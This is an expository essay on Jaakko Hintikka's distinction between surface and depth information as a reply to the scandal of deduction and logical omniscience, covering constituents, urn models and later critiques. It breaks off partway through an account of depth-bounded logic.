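# Hintikka's surface and depth information as a reply to logical omniscience

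## Why deduction seems uninformative and knowers seem omniscient

Jaakko Hintikka (1929–2015), a Finnish logician and philosopher, held that a sentence carries two kinds of information. Its depth information is everything that can be deduced from it, and deduction leaves this unchanged. Its surface information is the part revealed by reasoning up to a given level of complexity, and it grows as someone reasons.

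The distinction between surface and depth information addresses two awkward results. On the standard theory of information, no one learns anything new from a valid deduction, one whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. On the standard logic of knowledge, people know every consequence of what they know, however long the proof. Both results arise because the two theories define a sentence's information and a person's knowledge by the possibilities they exclude.

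### Information as excluded possibilities

Philosophers often credit Karl Popper (1934) with the idea that a statement is more informative the more it rules out. Carnap and Bar-Hillel developed this idea into a quantitative theory in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). Their running example is a census of three inhabitants, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each inhabitant falls into one of four classes, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The sentence "a is male" rules out 32 of them. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" rules out 60, leaving one for each of the four classes c might belong to.

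To get from counting to measuring, give every possibility a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let p(F) be the total weight of the possibilities in which the sentence F is true. This is a logical probability, fixed before any evidence comes in. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined two measures on it:

cont(F) = 1 − p(F)

inf(F) = −log₂ p(F)

The cont of a sentence F is the share of the possibilities that F excludes. Its inf is measured in bits, so each halving of the open possibilities adds one bit. If all the possibilities have equal weight, "a is male" has a cont of 1/2 and an inf of 1, while the longer sentence has a cont of 60/64, about 0.94, and an inf of 4.

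A logical truth such as "a is male or a is not male" holds in all 64 possibilities. Its p is 1, so its cont is 1 − 1 = 0 and its inf is −log₂ 1 = 0. If a conclusion G follows from premises F, every possibility that makes F true also makes G true. So p(F) cannot be larger than p(G), and neither cont(G) nor inf(G) can be larger than the value for F. For instance, the longer census sentence implies that b is female. That conclusion excludes 32 possibilities, all of which are among the 60 that the longer sentence already excludes. The content G adds to F, cont(F and G) − cont(F), is therefore zero.

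Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that, on their account, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, and neither does the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in one point, given the axioms of Euclidean geometry. They also accepted the odd result that a contradiction carries the most information of all, because it excludes everything. They allowed that mathematical statements might be highly informative in some other sense, such as the psychological information a sentence has for a particular person. Their own measure suits an "ideal" receiver who has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and knows every consequence of whatever facts come in. They compared this fiction to the ideal gas of physics, which is useful although no actual gas is ideal.

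Hintikka thought the problem went beyond a faulty idealisation. In *Logic, Language-Games, and Information* (1973) he recalled that C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy, and he added a "scandal of deduction", the failure to define the sense in which deductive reasoning is informative. In a passage that D’Agostino and Floridi quote at length in *The enduring scandal of deduction* (2009), a clever freshman hears that deductive reasoning is tautological and asks, "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?" Hintikka argued that there had to be such a sense, or logic and mathematics would have no point.

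### Knowing everything that follows

Hintikka had himself helped to build the other half of the problem. His *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave a possible-worlds reading of knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes the book as the foundational text of its field. Someone who has not looked outside must reckon with a situation in which it is raining and another in which it is dry. A glance at the window removes one of them. To know something, on this picture, is to have narrowed down the ways the world might be. The book worked with "model sets", which are sets of sentences, but Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, gives the clause in its modern form, which comes to this:

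The sentence "a knows that p" is true in a world w if and only if p is true in every world compatible with what a knows in w.

Suppose that a knows p₁, …, pₙ, and that q follows logically from them. By the clause, p₁, …, pₙ are all true in every world that is possible for all a knows. Since q follows from them, q is also true in all those worlds, so by the clause again a knows that q. The argument does not depend on the length of the proof or on whether a has ever seen one. A logical truth holds in every world, so everybody knows it, whatever else they know. Logicians call this consequence logical omniscience.

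Suppose a mathematician knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, but has never come across the theorem that every prime one greater than a multiple of four is the sum of two squares (for example, 13 = 4 + 9). The theorem follows from the axioms, so it holds in every world where they hold, and by the clause she already knows it. When she later reads a proof, her information gain, as measured by cont and inf, is zero for the same reason, since the theorem excludes no possibility that the axioms had left open. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, makes the same connection between the two problems and calls it absurd that anyone who knows Peano's axioms should know all their theorems.

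For some purposes, treating knowers as logically omniscient is a serious problem. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the example of computer security, where the whole question may be what an attacker who can't factor a large number can do. A logically omniscient attacker would already know the factors.

The problem is still open in epistemic logic. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (October 2026) warns that in S5, a standard logic of idealised knowledge, the knower still knows every consequence of what they know, and that realistic agents need further logics. Kubyshkina and Petrolo propose one in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026). They adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France"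 is logically equivalent to the same sentence with "and England either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France" added. The standard clause for knowledge treats equivalent sentences alike, so it implies that William knew the longer one too. Kubyshkina and Petrolo add the condition that an agent who does not grasp what a sentence is about counts as ignorant of it. This handles William's case but does much less for the mathematician, who understands every word of the theorem, because in their logic of "ignorance whether", an agent who grasps the topic of a logically valid formula still cannot be ignorant of whether it is true.

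### Early answers

One response to the scandal is to say, as Carl Hempel did in 1945, that a deduced conclusion is new only to the reasoner. From "this figure is a right triangle" we can deduce "this figure is a triangle", which repeats part of the premise. Hempel held that the Pythagorean theorem is related to the postulates of geometry in the same way. It may be psychologically new to us, because we had not noticed that the postulates implied it, but it asserts nothing objectively new.

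This answer has a lot in its favor. The same proof can surprise a student and not the teacher, so surprise varies from person to person, and it seems that deduction is safe because the conclusion claims nothing beyond the premises. But the answer gives no way to measure how much people learn from a proof, apart from asking them how surprised they were. It is also close to a view that Michael Dummett dismissed as nonsense, that someone who acknowledges the truth of the axioms thereby knows all the theorems.

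Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, gives a more careful version. He writes, "Propositions imply and people infer", and traces both puzzles to confusing implication with inference. Whether a conclusion follows is an objective matter, but finding out that it follows takes work. Unlike Hempel, he counts the result as knowledge, not just a psychological novelty, and he sees no need for a second kind of information to account for it.

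The distinction between implying and inferring is surely right, but it doesn't change the clause for "a knows that p", under which a knows whatever a's knowledge implies. A logic of knowledge that respects the distinction still has to describe the state of a person who has drawn some consequences and not others. Sagüillo himself reports the logician Johan van Benthem's view that reconciling the two sides remains an open issue.

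Hintikka's own answer in 1962 was to keep the logic and reinterpret it. He granted that a person can know p₁, …, pₙ and fail to know a consequence q, but he took the logic to show that her claim of ignorance is indefensible. Suppose the mathematician says, "I know the axioms, but I don't know whether that theorem about primes is true." She may be reporting her state of mind accurately, but if someone takes her through a proof by steps she accepts, it would be irrational for her to keep saying it. She could have reached the answer alone if she had followed the consequences of what she knew far enough. On this reading, the rules of epistemic logic are about which claims of ignorance can survive criticism, so the fact that real people overlook things no longer counts against the rules.

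The philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected to the word "indefensible". He pointed out that the person deserves criticism for neglecting to draw the consequences, but the statement that she has neglected them may be true. His more serious charge, which Max Hocutt took up, was circularity. Jago reconstructs this charge by asking what "indefensible" could mean.

Suppose "indefensible" means that there is an argument for q that the person would accept. This notion does not match Hintikka's logic. Nearly everyone accepts at once that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time, yet the system does not count this as known, because it is not a truth of logic. Conversely, the system counts as known some consequences that are too long for any person to parse, and it relies on arguments that an intuitionist, a logician who rejects certain classical forms of proof, will refuse. So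 "indefensible" has to mean that a logical proof of q from p₁, …, pₙ exists, whether or not the person would accept it. This definition matches the logic perfectly, but only trivially. It explains why knowledge of the premises should bring knowledge of q only by repeating that q is provable from them, which everyone already knew. Hocutt concluded that epistemic logic on this reading is "merely logic applied to the propositional contents" of knowledge claims.

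The charge seems fair against defensibility as a justification of the rules. It does not count against using them to model an ideal reasoner where the idealisation is harmless, as Jago agrees it sometimes is. Hintikka himself went beyond his 1962 answer. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989, first published in 1975), he calls the assumption of logical omniscience "obviously mistaken" and tries to avoid it by using worlds that only seem possible.

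### Quantifiers and the limits of mechanical checking

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested another possible escape from the scandal in the *Tractatus*, which is that in a suitable notation we could recognise what follows from what by mere inspection. This works for the census, where we can write out the 64 possibilities, mark the ones in which the premises are true, and check that the conclusion is true in all of them. If we could always translate arguments this way, conclusions would seem new because we habitually write in shorthand.

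Whether it is available depends on the language. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's language has names for a fixed number of individuals but no quantifiers (the expressions "for all" and "there is"). First-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, adds quantifiers. Quantifiers can be nested, and a sentence's quantifier depth is the length of its longest chain of nested quantifiers. "Someone is young" has depth 1. "Everyone admires someone" has depth 2 because it means "for all x there is a y such that x admires y".

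Wittgenstein's idea still works for quantified sentences in monadic logic, where predicates apply only to single individuals, as "young" and "male" do. With those two predicates there are four kinds of individual, and the truth of a quantified sentence depends only on which kinds exist. If there is at least one individual, there are 15 cases to check.

Polyadic logic also has relations between individuals, such as "admires" or "is taller than", and not all of its sentences can be checked with a finite table. Consider three statements: everyone has someone taller than them; nobody is taller than themselves; and if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. They are consistent, but only infinitely many people could make them all true, so a search through finite cases would never find a situation that fits. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm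 can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is valid, that is, true in every possible case. If a sentence is valid, a systematic search through proofs will eventually find a proof. If it is not, the search may run for ever, and there is no general way to tell that this is happening.

Suppose a measure of information gives zero to the logical truths of first-order logic and to nothing else. An algorithm that could always determine whether a sentence scores zero would also decide validity, and Church's theorem rules out such an algorithm. In another passage that D'Agostino and Floridi quote from the 1973 book, Hintikka wrote that measures of information "which are not effectively calculable are well-nigh absurd". We want a concept of information partly to take stock of what we know and what we do not, and we cannot do that with a measure whose values we have no method of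 finding.

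## How surface information grows while depth information stays fixed

Hintikka responded by measuring information over descriptions of the world that we can write down and check, even though some later turn out to be contradictory. He set out this approach in "Surface Information and Depth Information" (1970) and again in his 1973 book.

### Describing a world without naming anyone

In Carnap's theory the possibilities are "state descriptions". A state description includes, for every basic sentence such as "a is male", either that sentence or its negation. The 64 possible results of the census are state descriptions. To write them, we need a name for each inhabitant, and we have to know that a, b and c are the only inhabitants. Larese (2019), in *The Principle of Analyticity of Logic*, traces Hintikka's theory to his dissatisfaction with this requirement. Finding out which individuals exist,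 and how many, is part of science, so a theory of information should not assume that we already know this.

Hintikka therefore replaced state descriptions with constituents, which don't name individuals. A constituent is a list of the kinds of individual that exist, together with the claim that no other kinds exist. It is the fullest description of a world possible with a fixed vocabulary and quantifier depth.

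Suppose the only predicate is P and the world is not empty. Individuals come in two kinds, those that are P and those that are not, so there are three constituents:

- Everything is P.
- Nothing is P.
- Some things are P and some are not.

Any sentence in this vocabulary is equivalent to a list of constituents joined by "or". Hintikka called this list the sentence's distributive normal form. "Something is P", for example, is true if either the first or the third constituent is true. If the three constituents have equal weight, "everything is P" has a probability of 1/3 and carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, while "something is P" has a probability of 2/3 and carries about 0.58 bits.

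All three constituents describe worlds that could exist, as does every constituent in monadic logic. Deduction in monadic logic therefore still adds no information, which critics have held against Hintikka. It can add information when the vocabulary includes a relation.

### One relation, 512 kinds of individual

Suppose "admires" is the only relation and the quantifier depth is 2. To say what kind of individual Ann is, we first ask whether she admires herself, which has two possible answers. For any other person y, we then ask three questions: does Ann admire y, does y admire Ann, and does y admire y? The answers can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. For each of the eight, either at least one other person fits it or nobody does, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. So there are 2 × 256 = 512 kinds of individual.

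A constituent specifies, for each of the 512 kinds, whether any individuals of that kind exist, so there are 2⁵¹² candidate constituents, a number with 155 digits. Huang (2019) does the same count in *On Learning to Prove*, with "less than" as the relation, and points out that it includes the empty world, which has no individuals of any kind.

The normal form of a sentence can be just as unwieldy. Take "everyone admires someone". Of the 512 kinds, 32 have a list that includes nobody they admire. The sentence's normal form consists of all the constituents in which none of these 32 kinds exists, so it has 2⁴⁸⁰ members.

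### Contradictions that show and contradictions that hide

Many of these candidates describe no possible world. Suppose a constituent includes someone, say Ann, who admires exactly the people who do not admire themselves. Ann is one of the people, so she admires herself if and only if she does not. This is a contradiction, so nobody like Ann can exist. The puzzle of the barber who shaves exactly those who do not shave themselves has the same structure.

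The same check works on any of the 512 kinds. Ann must stand to herself in one of the eight ways, and her answer to the first question fixes which one. If her list omits that way, the description contradicts itself. Half of the 512 kinds fail this check. A consistent constituent can't contain any of those 256 kinds, so at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2⁵¹² candidates are consistent. *Formulas of first-order logic in distributive normal form* (Nelte, 1997) shows that, in general, the vast majority of constituents are inconsistent.

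Other checks are also mechanical. For example, if a constituent includes people who admire a self-admirer, its list of existing kinds must include self-admirers. Hintikka called a constituent trivially inconsistent if it fails tests like these, which need no greater quantifier depth than the constituent already has.

Some constituents pass every such test but are still inconsistent. Similarly, a set of square tiles with coloured edges may fit together in a small patch but be unable to cover a large floor, and we may find this out only by trying larger patches. For constituents, trying a larger patch corresponds to increasing the quantifier depth. Every constituent of depth d is equivalent to a disjunction of constituents of depth d + 1, each of which keeps the original description and adds one more layer. If all of these are trivially inconsistent, the original is inconsistent too. Otherwise,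 we expand the remaining ones in the same way.

For every inconsistent constituent, this process reaches a depth at which all the expansions are trivially inconsistent. This is because a contradiction in first-order logic always has a finite proof, which involves only finitely many individuals. Hintikka's argument for this contained an error, but Nelte proved the result for a closely related definition of trivial inconsistency.

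In general, we can't work out in advance how far we must expand an inconsistent constituent before its contradiction shows. Suppose an algorithm could give, for any constituent, a depth by which any contradiction in it would show. We could expand the constituent to that depth, and if no contradiction had appeared, it would be consistent. We could then decide whether a given sentence is contradictory by putting it into normal form and testing each constituent. A sentence is valid exactly when its negation is contradictory, so we could also decide validity, which Church proved no algorithm can do.

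### Two ways of giving out the weights

The two measures of information differ only in which constituents get weight:

- For depth information, only constituents that are in fact consistent have positive weight.
- For surface information at a given depth, every constituent that is not trivially inconsistent at that depth has positive weight.

In both cases p(F) is the total weight of the constituents that F allows, and the same formulas as before give cont(F) and inf(F). *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, a late abstract by Hintikka, describes the difference in terms of possibilities that are "merely apparent" and that only logical inference lets us disregard. These possibilities are included when calculating surface information but not depth information.

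The weights have to add up to 1 at every depth, so Hintikka needed a rule for reassigning the weight of a constituent that turns out to be inconsistent. Constituents form a tree, in which the descendants of a constituent are the more detailed constituents it expands into. Normally we divide a constituent's weight among its children that are not trivially inconsistent. If all its children are trivially inconsistent, we go back up the tree to the nearest ancestor that has descendants at the children's depth that are not trivially inconsistent, and divide the weight among those, so that it goes to the descriptions most like the refuted one.

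### A case with ten constituents

Suppose that ten constituents, numbered 1 to 10, pass the tests at some depth, and that each has a weight of 0.1. Let F allow constituents 1 to 4, and let G allow 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. At this depth F does not seem to imply G, because constituent 4 makes F true and G false.

The sentence "if F then G" excludes only constituent 4. Its probability is 0.9, so it carries −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits of surface information. When we expand everything by one level, all the children of constituent 4 turn out to be trivially inconsistent, so no weight is left on any case in which F is true and G is false. The probability of "if F then G" rises to 1, and its surface information falls to zero. G now allows every constituent that F still allows, so we can see that F implies G. Hintikka's general method of proof works the same way. We put the premise and the conclusion into normal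 form, expand them together, strike out what is trivially inconsistent, and stop when every constituent in the premise's list is also in the conclusion's.

To see what happens to F and G themselves, suppose that all ten constituents have the same parent, that the freed weight is shared equally, and that the other nine are consistent. Each of the nine ends up with a weight of 1/9. In bits, the results are:

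| Sentence | Surface information before | Surface information after | Depth information |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| G | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| If F then G | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The last column does not change, because the depth measure never gave constituent 4 any weight. The surface information of F has grown by about a quarter of a bit. Larese reports that, with suitable definitions, the surface information of a sentence approaches its depth information as we expand the sentence further and further.

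The table also shows that surface information does not grow for every sentence. G lost some because all the constituents it allows survived, and they now make up a larger share of what is left. Even F's gain depends on which constituents share a parent. If constituent 4 had shared a parent only with 1, 2 and 3, its weight would have gone to them, and F would have stayed at 1.32 bits. "If F then G" falls to zero however the weight is redistributed, so its fall is the better measure of what the deduction achieved.

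F can stand for the axioms a mathematician uses in a proof, and G for her theorem. Before the proof, "F" carries 1.32 bits and "F and G" carries 1.74, since the longer sentence allows only constituents 1 to 3. Adding the theorem to the axioms seems to rule something out. After the proof, the two sentences carry the same amount. On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, they carry the same amount even before the proof, because they are logically equivalent.

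Anyone who uses the same weights and works to the same depth gets the same numbers, however surprising they find the result. Hintikka wanted this objectivity in place of Hempel's answer that deduction brings only psychological novelty. If that were all it brought, he wrote, deduction would be "some sort of intellectual psychoanalysis".

### What can be computed, and what it is about

Hintikka objected to measures that we cannot calculate. Depth information is one of them, because calculating it would require us to strike out every inconsistent constituent. He preferred surface information because we can calculate it. There are finitely many constituents at any given depth, and we can use a mechanical test to find which of them to strike out.

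This argument is good in principle but awkward for Hintikka in practice. With one relation and a depth of 3, the number of kinds of individual is 2 to the power (1 + 2³⁵), which has more than ten billion digits. The number of constituents is 2 to the power of that number, so no computer will ever list them all. Huang, who would like to use constituents to train a program that proves theorems, warns that the ideas are not practical without modification. For someone trying to work out what she knows, a calculation that would outlast the universe is no more useful than one that does not exist. The two measures still differ, because the surface calculation is well defined at each stage of reasoning and can therefore at least model someone who has reached that stage and gone no further.

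Hintikka held that the surface information a reasoner gains when constituent 4 drops out concerns both the world and our concepts. The reasoner can now exclude a way things might have been, which is information about the world. But the excluded description never fitted any possible world and seemed as if it might only because of how we describe things, so the reasoner also learns about our concepts. Hintikka further argued that we cannot separate the two, because we would have to sort real possibilities from merely apparent ones in advance, which would require the algorithm that Church ruled out.

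The conceptual half of this seems right, but the factual half is more doubtful, since removing an impossible case does not distinguish the actual world from any other possible world. Still, before the refutation, a careful person who accepted F would have had to allow for G being false, and perhaps prepare for it. Afterwards she no longer has to, so her expectations about the world have changed even though she has observed nothing new.

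### Kant and the new individuals

Hintikka connected this with Immanuel Kant's view that mathematical truths are "synthetic" even though we know them without relying on experience. For Kant, a judgment is analytic if its predicate is contained in the concept of its subject, and synthetic if it goes beyond that concept. Hintikka believed that Kant had geometry in mind. To prove a theorem about a triangle, Euclid often draws a line that the theorem does not mention, and the proof depends on that line. Hintikka proposed that a step in an argument is analytic if it deals only with individuals already under discussion, and synthetic if it introduces new ones.

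Larese gives an example with coloured arrows between points. There are three premises:

- Wherever a red arrow runs from one point to another, there is a point between them, with a green arrow leading to it from the first and a green arrow leading from it to the second.
- The same holds for green arrows, with blue arrows leading to and from the point between.
- Ink spreads along blue arrows: if the point where the arrow starts is inked, so is the point where it ends.

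It follows that ink spreads along red arrows too. If a red arrow runs from a to b and a is inked, the first premise gives a point c between them. The second gives a point d between a and c, and a point e between c and b. Ink then spreads from a to d, c, e and b, in that order. The conclusion is about two points and no premise involves more than three, but the argument needed five.

An inference is analytic if constituents at the quantifier depth of the premise and conclusion are enough to show that it holds. It is synthetic to degree e if we have to expand the constituents by e more levels. Informative deductions are therefore the ones that require more complicated arrangements of individuals than we started with. Hintikka wrote in the 1973 book that "we can now vindicate Kant."

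This is shaky as history. Larese points out that Kant did not apply his analytic-synthetic distinction to logic, and that "7 + 5 = 12", Kant's best-known example of a synthetic judgment, is analytic under Hintikka's definition. The logical idea could be right even if Kant never held it.

The logical idea has its own difficulty in counting individuals. Part of the trouble is that the number an argument seems to need may depend on how we divide the argument up. In the ink argument, we can first prove that ink spreads along green arrows, which takes three points, and then use that result to prove that it spreads along red ones, which again takes three. No step involves more than three points at once.

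Larese (2023), in *Hintikka’s conception of syntheticity as the introduction of new individuals*, argues that Hintikka's count of individuals goes wrong even for single sentences. Hintikka counted the individuals in a sentence by adding its quantifier depth to the number of names or other free terms in it. Consider "something is F and something is G". Neither quantifier is inside the other, so the depth, and hence the count, is 1. But we need to think of two individuals to understand the sentence, because the thing that is F may not be the thing that is G.

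The error can also go the other way. "For all x, y and z, x bears R to y and y bears S to z" has a depth of 3. It means only that everything bears R to everything and everything bears S to everything. We can write this as "for all x and y, x bears R to y and y bears S to x", which involves only two individuals.

Hintikka had noticed something of the kind, and in a footnote he suggested counting nested quantifiers only if a chain of relations in the sentence connects their variables. This handles some cases, but not Larese's examples. The sentence about R and S still counts as 3, since y connects x to z. If we rewrite the other example as "there are an x and a y such that x is F and y is G", the new rule gives 1, although we still need two individuals.

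These examples do little to undermine the two measures of information. The measures need a way of grading sentences that assigns every sentence a level, allows only finitely many constituents at each level, and eventually exposes every contradiction as the level increases. Quantifier depth does this whether or not it counts individuals correctly. But Hintikka can no longer equate one more level of depth with one more individual, so he loses his way of measuring how synthetic an argument is. Larese keeps his original definition, on which a step is synthetic if it introduces a new individual into the discussion, and looks for a better way to count individuals.

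## Limiting what a knower must know, and the objections

A reasoner who has not yet found the contradiction in a description has to treat the description as a way the world might be. In 1975 Hintikka applied this idea to knowledge. If the possibilities a person takes seriously include some with hidden contradictions, she can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing all the theorems.

### The assumption Hintikka gave up

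In "Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated", Hintikka presented omniscience as a clash between four assumptions. In Jago's restatement they come to this:

1. A person knows that p if and only if p is true in every world that is possible for all she knows (her "epistemically possible" worlds).
2. Sometimes a person knows that p, and q follows logically from p, but she does not know that q.
3. A sentence is a logical truth if and only if it is true in every logically possible world.
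4. Every epistemically possible world is logically possible.

Assumptions 1, 3 and 4 together imply omniscience, as in the earlier argument. Assumptions 3 and 4 imply that "if p then q" holds in every epistemically possible world. It then follows from assumption 1 that anyone who knows that p also knows that q, which contradicts assumption 2.

In 1962 Hintikka kept the logic and called the person's claim of ignorance indefensible. Later he accepted assumption 2 as a fact about people and dropped assumption 4, which he thought philosophers usually made without noticing. People follow the consequences of what they know only so far, so they may have to consider options that "only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

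Dropping assumption 4 does not change which sentences are logical truths. In the general arrangement that Halpern and Pucella describe, validity depends only on a model's set of logically possible worlds. Knowledge depends only on the set of worlds that the agent considers possible, which may include worlds outside the first set.

The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to allow. If any collection of sentences counts as a world, someone could know "p and q" without knowing p, and the theory would place no limit on which logical consequences a person could fail to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes rational people as rejecting obvious absurdities while remaining open to subtle ones. A rational person may wonder whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false but should not wonder whether 0 is 1. Hintikka wanted worlds "so subtly inconsistent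 that the inconsistency could not be known" by an ordinary logician, however competent.

### Urns whose contents change

He found them in Veikko Rantala's *Urn models* (1975), which directly precedes Hintikka's article in the same journal. Rantala treated a quantifier as a draw from an urn. Two players test a sentence, one trying to verify it and the other to falsify it. The falsifier draws an individual at "for all x", and the verifier draws one at "there is an x". The sentence is true if the verifier can always win.

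In ordinary logic, every individual goes back into the urn before the next draw, whereas in an urn model the available individuals may change between draws. On Jago's definition, the first draw is always from the full domain, and the urn is never empty. A model is d-invariant if the full domain is available at each of the first d draws. Evaluating a sentence of quantifier depth d takes at most d draws, so a d-invariant model gives every sentence of depth d or less the same truth value as the corresponding ordinary model does.

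Suppose the domain contains only a and b. The relation R holds from a to a, from a to b and from b to b, but not from b to a. Both individuals are available at the first two draws, and only b at the third, so the urn is 2-invariant. Now consider this sentence of depth 3:

∀x∃y∀z(Rxy ∧ Ryz)

In words, for every x there is a y such that, for every z, x bears R to y and y bears R to z. If the falsifier draws a first, the verifier can answer with a, which bears R to everything. If the falsifier draws b, the verifier must answer with b, the only individual to which b bears R. In the ordinary model the falsifier then draws a and wins, because b does not bear R to a. In the urn the third draw can only be b, which bears R to itself, so the verifier wins. The sentence is therefore false in the ordinary model and true in the urn. The two models agree on every sentence of depth 2, such as "someone bears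 R to everyone".

That sentence is not itself contradictory, so it doesn't show why the urn counts as impossible. The urn counts as impossible because it makes a sentence true and one of its logical consequences false, which no possible world does. In ordinary logic, ∀x∀y∀z Ryz and ∀y∀z Ryz are equivalent, since x does not occur in Ryz. But the first is true in the urn, because the third draw must be b and both individuals bear R to b. The second is false, because it needs only two draws and the falsifier can draw b and then a.

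Hintikka used such urns to limit what a knower must know. A sentence q is a d-consequence of p if q is true in every d-invariant urn model that makes p true. Someone with logical competence d knows all the d-consequences of what she knows, but need not know its other consequences. For a person of competence 2, the urn with the missing third draw is possible, so she may know ∀x∀y∀z Ryz without knowing ∀y∀z Ryz.

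### How well the urns match the constituents

Huang explains Hintikka's impossible possible worlds as inconsistent constituents that pass the mechanical tests at one depth but fail them at a greater depth. Similarly, in the urn model, a constituent lists the kinds of individual that can turn up at each draw. If it contains a hidden contradiction, no fixed population could supply all those kinds, though a changing one might.

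On Jago's definition, however, the match is not exact. A d-invariant urn satisfies the same sentences of depth d as an ordinary model, so any constituent of depth d that is true in such an urn is consistent. The constituents that matter for surface information at depth d are the inconsistent ones that pass the tests, and none of them is true in any d-invariant urn.

This makes the limit on knowledge much weaker than it looks. If p and q both have depth d or less and q follows from p, then q is a d-consequence of p, however long the proof. The premises of the argument about ink and coloured arrows have depth 3 or less, so anyone of competence 3 who knows them also knows the conclusion, although the argument needed five points. No algorithm could work out, for every d, what a person of competence d must know. Every sentence has some depth, so such an algorithm would decide validity.

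Dropping the invariance requirement goes too far the other way. Mendonça (2022), in *Game Semantics, Quantifiers and Logical Omniscience*, reports a theorem that a constituent is true in some unrestricted urn model if its quantifier-free parts are jointly consistent in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Almost no quantified sentence is then an obvious truth. For example, an urn could contain only things that are P at the first draw and only things that are not P at the second. The sentence "for all x and y, x is P and y is not P" would then be true, though it is plainly absurd to anyone who understands it.

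The constituents give a better limit on what a person must know. We can treat each constituent of depth d that passes the tests and fits what she knows as one of her possibilities. She then knows whatever holds in all of them, which a mechanical procedure can in principle determine. This version keeps the link with surface information, because a consequence stays unknown until she expands the constituents far enough to reveal it.

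### One theorem too many

The number d is supposed to measure a person's ability. French (2015), in *A Sequent Calculus for Urn Logic*, describes it as the number of draws determined by the agent's cognitive capacities. Hintikka used quantifier depth because he thought a person has to consider d draws to spell out to herself what a sentence of depth d means, and is not logically required to consider more.

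Jago objects with a dilemma. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem of depth n but has never thought about a sentence of depth n − 1, on an unrelated subject, that also follows from what she knows. If understanding her theorem takes n draws, her competence must be at least n. All the worlds she considers possible are then n-invariant, so she counts as knowing the unrelated sentence too. We could avoid this by allowing her some worlds that are less than n-invariant. But the degree of invariance of her worlds would then have no clear connection with her competence, since she has just proved a theorem of depth n.

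The first half of the dilemma is a bigger problem for Hintikka than Jago suggests. If the axioms a reasoner uses are no deeper than the theorem, she already knows the theorem as soon as she understands it well enough to try to prove it.

A defender could give up the single number. In the earlier example with ten constituents, a reasoner might expand constituent 4 and find its contradiction without examining the other nine. Her state of knowledge would then depend on which descriptions she had ruled out, and proving one theorem would not give her an unrelated one. This avoids both halves of the dilemma, but the resulting theory can only describe what she has worked out. It can't predict what a person of a given ability will know.

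Mendonça avoids a competence number differently, by requiring that any individual already drawn stay available for later draws. This rules out the urn in the worked example, where the individual a can come up at the first draw and be missing at the third. The idea is that anyone who understands "for all x" knows at least to apply it to the individuals already under discussion, but may still miss a consequence that depends on thinking of a new individual. Unlike ordinary first-order logic, the resulting logic is decidable, so a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a sentence is valid in it.

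### What the urns leave out

None of these repairs helps with arguments that have no quantifiers. These arguments involve no draws from the urn, so changing its contents makes no difference. As Jago points out, Rantala's theorems imply that everyone knows every propositional tautology and that knowledge is closed under propositional consequence.

We can write the rules and clues of a sudoku puzzle in propositional logic, with a basic sentence for each digit in each square, 729 in all. The completed grid follows from the rules and clues, so on the urn account, anyone who knows them already knows the solution.

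The proposal does little better with monadic logic. We can rewrite any monadic sentence with a quantifier depth of 1, and the first draw is always from the full domain. So even a person of the lowest competence misses none of the consequences of her knowledge once it is in that form. Monadic deduction likewise adds nothing on the measure of information, and Hintikka took propositional deduction to be uninformative too. A measure that gives zero for both branches of logic seems to leave out some of what we learn from deduction.

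Hintikka's surface and depth information differ only in logic with relations, and he had a principled reason for this. He objected to measures that we have no method of calculating. We have a method for propositional and monadic logic, and undecidability begins only when relations are added.

D’Agostino and Floridi reply that a method can exist and still be useless. A truth table, the standard method for propositional logic, has a row for every way of assigning true and false to the basic sentences, so n basic sentences require 2ⁿ rows. The table for the sudoku has 2⁷²⁹ rows, a number with 220 digits. Shortcuts help with many problems, but most computer scientists believe that no method can decide propositional validity in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the problem's length. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a fast method for this problem would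 give fast methods for a large class of others that nobody knew how to solve quickly. D’Agostino and Floridi therefore rewrite Hintikka's complaint with "feasibly calculable" in place of "effectively calculable".

They concede that truth tables give a well-defined sense in which propositional logic is trivial. But a table that nobody could finish fails Hintikka's own test, because it does not help people take stock of what they know. The argument seems right, although it counts equally against surface information.

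### Counting nested assumptions

In place of Hintikka's theory, D'Agostino and Floridi propose a series of weaker logics, called depth-bounded logics, that approach classical propositional logic step by step. In *Depth-Bounded Logic for Realistic Agents*, D'Agostino (2013) presents them as models of reasoners with limited resources.

These logics separate information that a person actually has from "virtual" information, which she assumes for the sake of argument. Suppose she knows "A or B", "not A" and "if B then C". She can infer B from the first two, and then C from B and the third. Neither step uses virtual information, so the inferential depth is 0.

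Now suppose she knows "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C". C follows, but she doesn't know which of A and B is true, so none of the simple rules gets her started. She has to make a temporary assumption:

- Suppose A is true. Then C follows from "if A then C".
- Suppose A is false. Then B follows from "A or B", and C follows from "if B then C".

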